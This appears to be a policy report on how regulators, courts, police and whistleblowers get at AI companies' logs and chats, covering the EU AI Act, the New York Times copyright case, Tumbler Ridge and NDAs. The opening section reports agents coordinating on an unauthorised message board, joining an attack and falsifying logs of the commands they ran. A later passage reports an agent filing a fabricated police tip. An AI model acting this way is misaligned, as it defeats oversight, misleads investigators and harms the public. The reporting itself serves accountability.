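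Three researchers from METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining agent logs from the Hugging Face breach, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). They found that more than 1,200 agents, which should have worked separately, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

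The assessment covered mainly 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised boards since May. It did not establish when OpenAI learned of the boards. Hawley complained that the researchers could not question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. Representative Greg Casar objected that OpenAI had picked the investigators and supervised their access. A regulator with compulsory powers could choose which period to investigate and appoint its own experts.

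Even complete agent logs may be unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had at some point made it look as though they had run different commands from the ones they had run. METR described the falsification it found as small in scale. An investigator would still be wise to demand network records and server logs too, because an agent may be unable to alter those.

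FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that reviews of logs showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, according to Infobae. That is hard to reconcile with an unauthorised message board, unless he meant that the agents were pursuing a goal their developers had set by means the developers had not intended. The two descriptions could lead to different remedies, and outsiders can't tell which is accurate without the underlying records.

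The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Ferguson co-chairs, announced in October that AI companies must report incidents immediately. An agency could use these reports to decide which logs to demand, but it would still depend on the company to recognise an incident and admit it.

### The European Commission's powers

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over the technical documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, along with any other information necessary to assess its compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a violation, but its request must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline.

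Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself when the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can therefore run its own tests, whereas an American agency that receives a company's test results would have to take much of the testing on trust.

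These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and the Commission sent its first binding requests that month. A company that refuses information or access, or gives misleading answers, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act does not mention user logs, and most questions about compliance would not require them. If the Commission did ask for chats, it would have to show why they were necessary, and European data protection law would still apply. The Act provides a clearer basis for requesting agent logs, because providers of models with systemic risk must document and report serious incidents. If the Commission found a report incomplete, it could demand the records behind it.

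### The ChatGPT logs in the copyright litigation

Civil litigants often want the chats of one opponent, such as a spouse in a divorce. They can ask the opponent for the chats, and the *Heppner* decision makes it harder for the opponent to withhold them as privileged. Litigants can also subpoena OpenAI, but the company accepts only subpoenas issued or recognised by a court in California. OpenAI notifies the user where it legally can, and it may object if the litigant has not first tried to get the chats from the opponent.

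In a much larger demand, The New York Times and other publishers sought ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduces their articles or provides a substitute for them. They are suing OpenAI for training its models on their work without permission, in a federal case in Manhattan that combines 16 lawsuits.

Press accounts often confuse the preservation order in this case with the later production orders, which made OpenAI give logs to the other side.

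On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The publishers suing OpenAI feared that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall would be especially likely to delete their chats. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

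According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), the publishers asked OpenAI to produce 120 million logs, OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, and the publishers accepted. The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so these were not the logs kept under that order. In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample for the plaintiffs' works and hand over only the matching conversations, arguing that 99.99% of the logs had nothing to do with the case.

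Wang rejected the proposal in November and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million de-identified logs. She reasoned that logs without any copied text could still be relevant to fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work. That defence depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers harm the market for the originals, and a search for copied passages would miss an answer that replaces an article without quoting it.

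Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Under that deferential standard, he did not have to decide whether he would have struck the same balance himself. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but distinguished users from the targets of a wiretap, because they had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. The reasoning resembles the third-party doctrine, although the dispute concerned civil evidence, not the Fourth Amendment.

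The publishers soon asked for more logs. On 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million, generated before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as recently discovered and anonymous. Together the two orders cover 108 million logs, close to the 120 million the publishers first requested.

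Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July the publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them. In August OpenAI denied violating a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. The penalties could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20-million-chat sample in its defence, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). As of 2 November, the court had not ruled on whether the main claims need a trial.

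#### Do the safeguards protect users?

The judges relied on three safeguards: a sample instead of the full logs, de-identification, and a protective order that restricts how the parties may use the evidence (summarised in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026).

Lee says the sample is 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, but the court puts it at less than 0.05%. The court's figure fits a total of tens of billions of logs, since 20 million is 0.05% of 40 billion. If every log were equally likely to be selected at that rate, a single conversation would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being in the sample, and somebody with 1,000 conversations would have about a 39% chance of having at least one included. Sampling therefore keeps most of what any person wrote out of the evidence, but heavy users may still have some conversations included.

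A smaller sample might have been enough for some purposes. If OpenAI was right that only 1 log in 10,000 was relevant, a random sample of 1 million would contain about 100 relevant logs, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 20%. A sample of 20 million would contain about 2,000 and reduce the margin to about 4%. The publishers have a reasonable case for the larger number if they need separate estimates for each newspaper or period. OpenAI had also weakened its position by proposing 20 million itself.

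De-identification works well on names, phone numbers and email addresses but less well on biographical details. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names, and New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches. Their task was easier because AOL had grouped each person's searches under one number. Conversations sampled individually at random reveal less about each user, but one long chat can still contain a CV or a detailed account of a divorce. If 1% of the 20 million chat logs contained a name and address, software that removed 99% of those would still leave 2,000.

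The protective order has to cover any identifying details that de-identification misses. It can bar a newspaper's reporters from searching the logs for stories, and a court can punish anyone who violates it, but it can't prevent a hacker from stealing a copy held by a law firm or an expert. Most users will never know whether their chats are in the sample, so they can't object.

The safeguards are probably adequate against misuse by the publishers, who have little reason to identify users and much to lose if they try, but they are weaker against theft. The court could have reduced the risk of theft by requiring the publishers' experts to analyse the logs on a secure system that OpenAI controlled, although the experts would then have needed protection against OpenAI watching their work.

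### From civil evidence to criminal evidence

A preservation order forbids deletion but does not stop the company from disclosing the data to others with a right to it. If a user deleted a ChatGPT conversation on 1 June 2025, OpenAI would ordinarily have erased it by early July. Because of Wang's order, the company would still have had it in August, when a detective investigating the user for fraud could have sought it with a warrant for the account, even without any connection to the copyright case. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the preserved data, but that internal restriction would not have excused the company from complying with a valid warrant.

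The copies produced to the publishers are less useful to the police because they lack account names. A prosecutor might still want them, for example to look for a distinctive prompt, and could send the publishers' lawyers a grand jury subpoena. The Stored Communications Act would probably not apply to the lawyers, who don't provide a communications or computing service. The main obstacle might be the protective order, and federal appeals courts disagree about when a grand jury subpoena overrides one. In the Second Circuit, which includes New York, the order normally prevails unless the court should not have granted it or the grand jury shows a compelling need. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, the subpoena prevails automatically.

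The FTC may share material it obtains through civil investigative demands with federal and state law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential and use it only for official purposes. An incident log that OpenAI produced for a consumer protection inquiry could therefore reach a prosecutor considering computer-crime charges.

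## When companies report users to the police without an order

A company can also contact the police on its own initiative. Its software flags a conversation, an employee reads it, and the company reports it to officers who may never have heard of the user. No judge has reviewed the evidence at that point, so whose conversations the police see depends largely on the company's own rules.

### From automated flag to police referral

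OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles misuse. OpenAI looks for it with automated systems, including classifiers, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When these systems flag something, a trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

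Most users banned for violence are not reported to the police. Under its earlier rules, OpenAI did not refer conversations about suicide or self-harm to the police either, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*.

Anthropic also uses detection models, and it concedes in *Our Approach to User Safety* that they produce both false positives and false negatives. Its human reviewers can refer serious cases to the police. Its privacy policy lets it disclose personal data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for one of four purposes, which *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, lists:

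- complying with the law or an enforceable government request
- preventing serious harm to a person or property
- dealing with fraud or other illegal activity
- enforcing Anthropic's terms and protecting the rights and safety of the company and others.

### The emergency exception

Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act bars covered providers from giving customers' content to outsiders, with an exception for emergencies. A provider may give content to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A similar exception covers non-content data. Both exceptions are optional, and a provider that honestly misjudges an emergency does not break the law.

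Anthropic's policy is broader than the exception because it includes harm to property. If the Act covers chatbots, a threat to burn down an empty warehouse might not justify handing over the chat. Anthropic could argue that the user consented by accepting the policy, but a court might not count that as consent because few people read the clause.

The exception also does not clearly let a company send a chat to foreign police, such as Canada's, because the Act defines a "governmental entity" as an American federal, state or local body. In a foreign emergency, the company could send its warning through the FBI. It could also give the foreign police the user's name and address, because the Act lets providers share non-content data with anyone other than an American government body.

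### Child sexual abuse material

Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users risks a fine of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report. The statute uses the Stored Communications Act's definition of a provider, so a ruling that chatbots fall outside that Act could remove this duty too.

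OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. The total was about 160 times the number of government requests for user data the company received in the same period. Anthropic made 15,079 reports, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for previously unknown images produced another 2,018.

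The law requires companies to report what they know about, but not to search for it. OpenAI and Anthropic scan voluntarily, which matters when a case reaches court.

### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a company's own searches, but it limits what officers may do with the results. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed officers to repeat a private party's search without a warrant, as long as they did not go beyond it.

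In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC without opening it, and an analyst there opened the email and all four images. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote for the Tenth Circuit that NCMEC was a government body or at least acted as the government's agent, and that the analyst had conducted a new search by looking at more than AOL had. The evidence remained admissible under the good-faith exception.

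Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether police need a warrant to open files that match a known hash but that no company employee has viewed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have let officers open them without one, because a match makes the contents almost certain. The Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) and the Second Circuit in *United States v. Maher* (2024) held that the company's private search did not excuse officers from getting a warrant.

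Referrals about violence mostly avoid this problem because an employee reads the messages before the company calls the police. Officers can then read the same messages, but they would normally need a warrant for the rest of the account. A classifier's report of a new image is riskier if nobody at the company has looked at the image, since the software is estimating what the image shows instead of matching it to a known file.

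A law requiring AI companies to scan every chat could make offenders harder to convict. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests by private railways, because federal rules required some of the tests and strongly encouraged others. If Congress required scanning, defendants would argue that the companies were searching for the government without a warrant or any suspicion. Courts have generally rejected this argument when companies scan voluntarily for their own business reasons, but they might accept it for compulsory scanning.

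### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school.

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, after its software flagged discussions of gun violence and staff reviewed them. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to warn the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. The leaders decided not to. OpenAI said the account had not shown "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*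 (2026). The company also said that too many referrals would raise privacy concerns and that an unannounced police visit can be distressing.

The shooter got around her ChatGPT ban by using a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, described a journalist's finding that the chatbot had told her how to get around its safeguards. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, described a later media report alleging that it had also advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. If that is right, the chats OpenAI reviewed in June were probably not the only warning signs.

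#### What OpenAI changed

On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company would refer the same account to the police if it were discovered today. OpenAI's criteria now allow for users who pose a risk without discussing a target, a method and a time. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which the software flags violence.

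OpenAI had begun revising its referral rules several months before the letter, so at least some of the work probably predates the shooting. It apparently did not apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Solomon then addressed this gap in March by asking OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

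#### What Canadian authorities proposed

Justice minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation if OpenAI did not change its approach quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes (2026) urged ministers to bring chatbots under a revised version of that proposed law. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked for changes to the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held responsible for crimes arising from their products.

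On 21 September British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco for negligence, supplying a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. OpenAI gave the chats to the RCMP after the attack but refused to show them to provincial officials, and the province wants the court to order their release.

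According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that the company's leaders applied a higher threshold. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, but his apology doesn't establish what the reviewers concluded.

### The Florida cases

Anthropic contacted the police about a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who allegedly told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. A message the next day mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's software had flagged the conversation, and a reviewer had judged the threat credible. Deputies arrested her at home, and the case became public in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*.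 She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary and reportedly denied planning an attack (RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*).

The alleged threat named a target and a weapon, which makes it a much easier case than the one OpenAI says it saw in June 2025. The alleged threat doesn't show that Anthropic's threshold would have led it to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and nobody can know whether the woman would have attacked anyone.

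Her prosecution raises the separate question of whether a chat with an AI can be a criminal threat. Florida law makes it a felony to send or post a written threat of a mass shooting in any manner in which another person may view it. Prosecutors can argue that a Claude chat qualifies because Anthropic's staff may read it. But in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment requires prosecutors to prove the speaker was at least reckless about whether others would take the words as a threat. Someone who believed that only a machine would read her words has a plausible defence.

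Tom's Hardware reports that in August Anthropic told the police about a user who had threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and claimed to have bought a rifle, but that the police neither arrested nor charged him. OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI over a March message about killing his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. Outsiders can't tell how often Anthropic's referrals lead to charges, because its counts leave them out.

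OpenAI also faces a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's attorney general sued the company separately in June 2026, citing the same shooting.

American tort law seldom requires anyone to protect a stranger from a third person, which supports the argument that OpenAI had no duty to warn. In the best-known exception, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. A court would have to extend that reasoning from therapists to chatbot companies. Plaintiffs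 can avoid this difficulty by arguing that the product itself contributed to the violence. OpenAI's claim that it could not have known is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because its staff had read some of the shooter's chats.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Its software flags 99% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then refer 90% of the flagged planners and 1% of the flagged harmless users to the police. Under a looser rule, they would refer 95% of the flagged planners and 5% of the flagged harmless users.

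| Group | Planning an attack | Harmless | Share planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Users the software flags | 99 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Users the reviewers refer | 89 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| Users they refer under the looser rule | 94 | About 5,000 | 2% |

The software is very accurate, but about 999 of every 1,000 people it flags are harmless, because harmless users vastly outnumber planners. Human review helps a great deal, yet the police would still visit about 11 harmless people for every planner. The looser rule would catch five more planners but would lead to about 4,000 more visits to harmless people. Some people would accept 800 needless visits to stop one mass shooting, but a visit from armed officers can itself go badly.

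Anthropic's enforcement figures show that mistakes happen. The company says it banned 11.4 million accounts for all kinds of violations in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals. Users can't undo a police visit the way they can recover a banned account on appeal.

### Should companies have a duty to warn?

The argument for a duty to warn the police is that the company may be the only one who knows about the danger, and a warning takes little effort. British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that "one telephone call" could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. At present, a company can decide not to call for reasons unrelated to safety, such as avoiding bad publicity. The best counterargument is that a company usually knows much less about a user than a therapist knows about a patient they have met. If the company had called in June 2025, the police might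 have learned only that a teenager had written about gun violence, and it is uncertain whether they could have stopped an attack eight months later.

The main argument against a duty to report is that companies afraid of lawsuits would report almost everything. Officers would have less time for real threats, and troubled people might stop talking about violent thoughts, even to a system that could direct them to help. Futurism warns that somebody could also impersonate an enemy and type threats to send armed police to the enemy's home. AI agents might file false reports too. TechRadar describes an Anthropic agent that, during testing, submitted a fabricated witness tip to a police portal for murder cases.

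The best reply is that a legislature could write a narrow duty, one that requires a warning only when a human reviewer has concluded that a user poses a credible risk of serious violence, and that protects companies from liability for reasonable decisions. In the illustrative example, this would spare about 99,000 of the 100,000 harmless people from being reported to the police.

A narrow duty to report seems better than leaving the decision entirely to the company, but it would give companies a reason to review fewer chats, since they would not have to report dangers they had not found. Requiring companies to review chats would bring back the Fourth Amendment problem with compulsory scanning. Whether a narrow duty would have applied in Tumbler Ridge depends on what OpenAI's reviewers concluded in June 2025, which is disputed.

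## Confidentiality agreements and what they cannot forbid

In 2025, some OpenAI employees wanted to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but the company's leaders decided against it. Employees who consider going to the authorities on their own after such a decision have usually signed contracts that seem to forbid it.

A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, forbids staff from revealing the company's non-public information. If they do, the company can sue for damages or ask a court to order them to stop. Companies tend to define confidential information so broadly that an employee can't easily tell what is safe to mention. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if the criticism is true and reveals nothing secret.

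Equity can be a stronger deterrent than either. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares or similar units, which employees often can't sell until the company allows it. If the company can cancel those units, it can penalize a critic without going to court, and the critic has to sue to get them back.

An arbitration clause sends that dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court, so there is no jury and usually no published ruling that could help later employees. The clause does not stop anyone from reporting to the government. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an employee's arbitration agreement does not bind a federal agency that brings its own case.

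### OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. The company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, but he did not sign. According to a statement reproduced by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #8*, the paperwork and his communications with OpenAI made it clear that he would lose his vested equity, which he had already earned, within 60 days if he refused. Sayidali and colleagues report that the equity was worth nearly $2 million.

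Vox made the terms public in May. Its reporter wrote that the agreement banned criticism for life and that even acknowledging that it existed was a violation, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Documents later leaked to Vox showed that he and other executives had signed papers containing the equity terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. He may have signed them without reading them. His point that OpenAI never took back any equity is a limited defence, because the threat had already worked on everyone who signed to keep theirs.

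On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Outsiders can't tell how many people these mutual agreements still bind.

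In June one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates how companies treat investors. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements barred staff from reporting securities violations to the agency and made them give up any reward for doing so, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent reports to regulators. In August Republican senator Grassley (2024) asked the company how many employees had requested its permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether it had granted those requests.

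The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, knows of no publicly disclosed action since.

### The Right to Warn letter

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published an open letter. All four signatories still at OpenAI withheld their names. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to make four commitments:

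- not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

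The signatories said existing whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and this was largely right for private companies. But some of the contract terms they complained about were already partly unenforceable, since no agreement could lawfully stop an employee from reporting suspected securities fraud to the SEC.

The fourth request was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that it would in effect let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they thought it was right, and that such disclosures could be dangerous. The request is narrower than that. It requires employees to try an adequate anonymous process first and to avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily. But until a company created such a process, employees would have been free to go public at once, so Achiam had a point about the immediate effect.

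In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signatories, distinguishes trade secrets, which could help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. A rule based on that distinction would let an employee reveal that managers had ignored a warning, but not how the model works. It would not prevent every dangerous disclosure, because a reliable way to defeat a model's safeguards may be unsafe to publish even if it has little commercial value.

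### Laws that override the contract

SEC Rule 21F-17(a) prohibits impeding anyone from communicating directly with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement over such communication, or threatening to, counts as impeding. Whistleblower Network News points out that the rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. The SEC can act on a contract's wording without proof that it silenced anyone.

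The rule does not cover reports to other agencies or dangers unrelated to securities law, though a safety failure can become a securities matter if the company misleads investors about it. Penalties have also fallen. J.P. Morgan paid $18 million in January 2024, but in May 2026 Foot Locker paid $148,000 over agreements that 148 former staff had signed, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). Foot Locker's penalty came to $1,000 per agreement, whereas Kokotajlo stood to lose nearly $2 million by refusing to sign his.

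A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), protects a person from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers trade secrets in court documents filed under seal. The official must be federal, state or local, so the statute does not protect a disclosure to a foreign regulator. Because the statute mentions only trade-secret law, the company could still try to sue for breach of contract, although a court might refuse to enforce a contract that hides a crime.

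The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the board that enforces the Act ruled that an employer can break the law merely by offering departing staff a severance agreement with a broad ban on criticism. The board's membership changes with each administration, and new members often reverse such rulings.

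The Act excludes supervisors, including anyone who uses independent judgment to assign or responsibly direct other employees' work, so the head of a small safety team may have no protection under it. Protection also depends on what employees are discussing. Two researchers who complain about working nights to rush a safety test are discussing their working conditions, but a warning that the model could help terrorists is mainly about danger to the public.

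California restricts gag clauses more than federal law does. Employers there can't use non-disparagement or severance terms to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and they can't prohibit staff from reporting suspected violations of law to a government agency. They also generally can't forbid employees to discuss working conditions. Google agreed to pay $27 million to settle a case over its confidentiality agreements, according to The Washington Post. These rules mostly leave trade secrets protected and do little to protect employees who warn about dangers that break no law.

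SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, partly fills that gap. It bars these developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects.

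### One memo, four recipients

Suppose a safety researcher at a frontier developer in San Francisco writes a memo reporting that a new model gave testers usable help with a biological weapon, and that managers cut the tests short but the company told investors it had completed them. The memo also explains how one of the safeguards works, which is a trade secret. She supervises nobody, and her job is to assess such risks.

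| Recipient | What helps her | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The SEC | Rule 21F-17 covers the claim about investors. Trade-secret immunity applies if she reports in confidence | Material unrelated to any suspected violation |
| A member of Congress | Trade-secret immunity probably applies, because a member is a federal official. SB 53 may also apply | Rule 21F-17 does not apply, and the company could try a contract claim |
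| A private outside evaluator | The company's own permission, if its agreement with the evaluator covers the memo | Almost everything else, including the trade secret |
| A journalist | California law may cover unlawful acts and working conditions. Federal labour law may help if she acts with colleagues | The trade secret, and any warning that concerns neither |

Much of her protection depends on the sentence about investors. Without it, she may have no violation of law to report, in which case neither the SEC rule nor trade-secret immunity would protect her. SB 53 could still protect a report to the state attorney general, because a biological weapon could plausibly meet the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries. A model that gave individual users dangerous medical advice might never meet that threshold.

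Trade-secret immunity also depends on the evaluator's status. Staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation are federal officials, so the immunity could cover a disclosure to them. It would not cover the same memo sent to METR, a private organisation, or to Britain's AI Security Institute. Permission to work with an evaluator may not make clear which documents an employee can share. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI fired the technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. He says he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, while the company says he mishandled sensitive information.

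The researcher could show the whole memo to a lawyer in confidence before sending it to anyone else. Trade-secret immunity covers that disclosure if her sole purpose is to report a suspected violation. The lawyer could then remove the description of the safeguard from any copy meant for a journalist.

### When the evidence contains users' chats

Suppose the memo has an appendix of 40 conversations in which users got around the safeguard. Trade-secret immunity does not settle whether the researcher may disclose them, because it is no defence to claims under privacy law or the Stored Communications Act. The immunity statute also explicitly excludes acts that other laws prohibit. The analysis that follows is based on the statutes' wording, not on court rulings about AI whistleblowers.

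If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it forbids "a person or entity providing" the service to give users' content to outsiders, with certain exceptions. On a narrow reading, only the company is the provider, so the ban doesn't apply to an employee acting against its wishes. The counterargument is that a company can act only through people, and users would have little protection if any employee could lawfully hand over their chats. The narrow reading fits the words better, but an employee could spend a lot on lawyers before a court agreed.

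The Act permits disclosure with a user's consent or in what the provider believes is an emergency, but it has no exception for whistleblowing. Lawmakers could write one like the exception in US health privacy rules, which lets a hospital worker disclose patient information to a health oversight agency or a lawyer when the worker believes in good faith that the hospital has broken the law or endangered patients.

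The Act lets a provider share non-content data, such as users' names and login times, with anyone except an American government body. If the Act applied to the researcher, then, oddly, sending a list of this data to a regulator would put her at greater risk under it than sending the list to a newspaper. Her confidentiality agreement and general privacy law would favour disclosure to the regulator.

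How she obtained the chats also matters, because the Act separately prohibits accessing stored communications without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. An employee who reviewed the conversations as part of her job is in a better position than one who searched the logs for material to take outside the company. Users could also sue for invasion of privacy, especially if the chats became public, and California's constitutional right to privacy applies against private parties as well as the government.

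She can reduce these risks by leaving the chats out of the memo. It could state that the safeguard failed in 40 conversations and give their dates and the name of the internal folder. An investigator could then describe the records precisely in a legal demand. Closely paraphrasing the chats is riskier than counting them, because the Act may treat a paraphrase as content. Removing names protects users' privacy but does not clearly take the text outside the Act. Logs from internal tests of the company's own agents seldom raise these problems.

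### What the companies' agreements say now

OpenAI has dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. It still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. It cites the technology's importance to national security as a reason. It names the SEC and California's attorney general among the agencies that employees may contact. Its Raising Concerns Policy has separate sections on AI safety concerns and external reporting.

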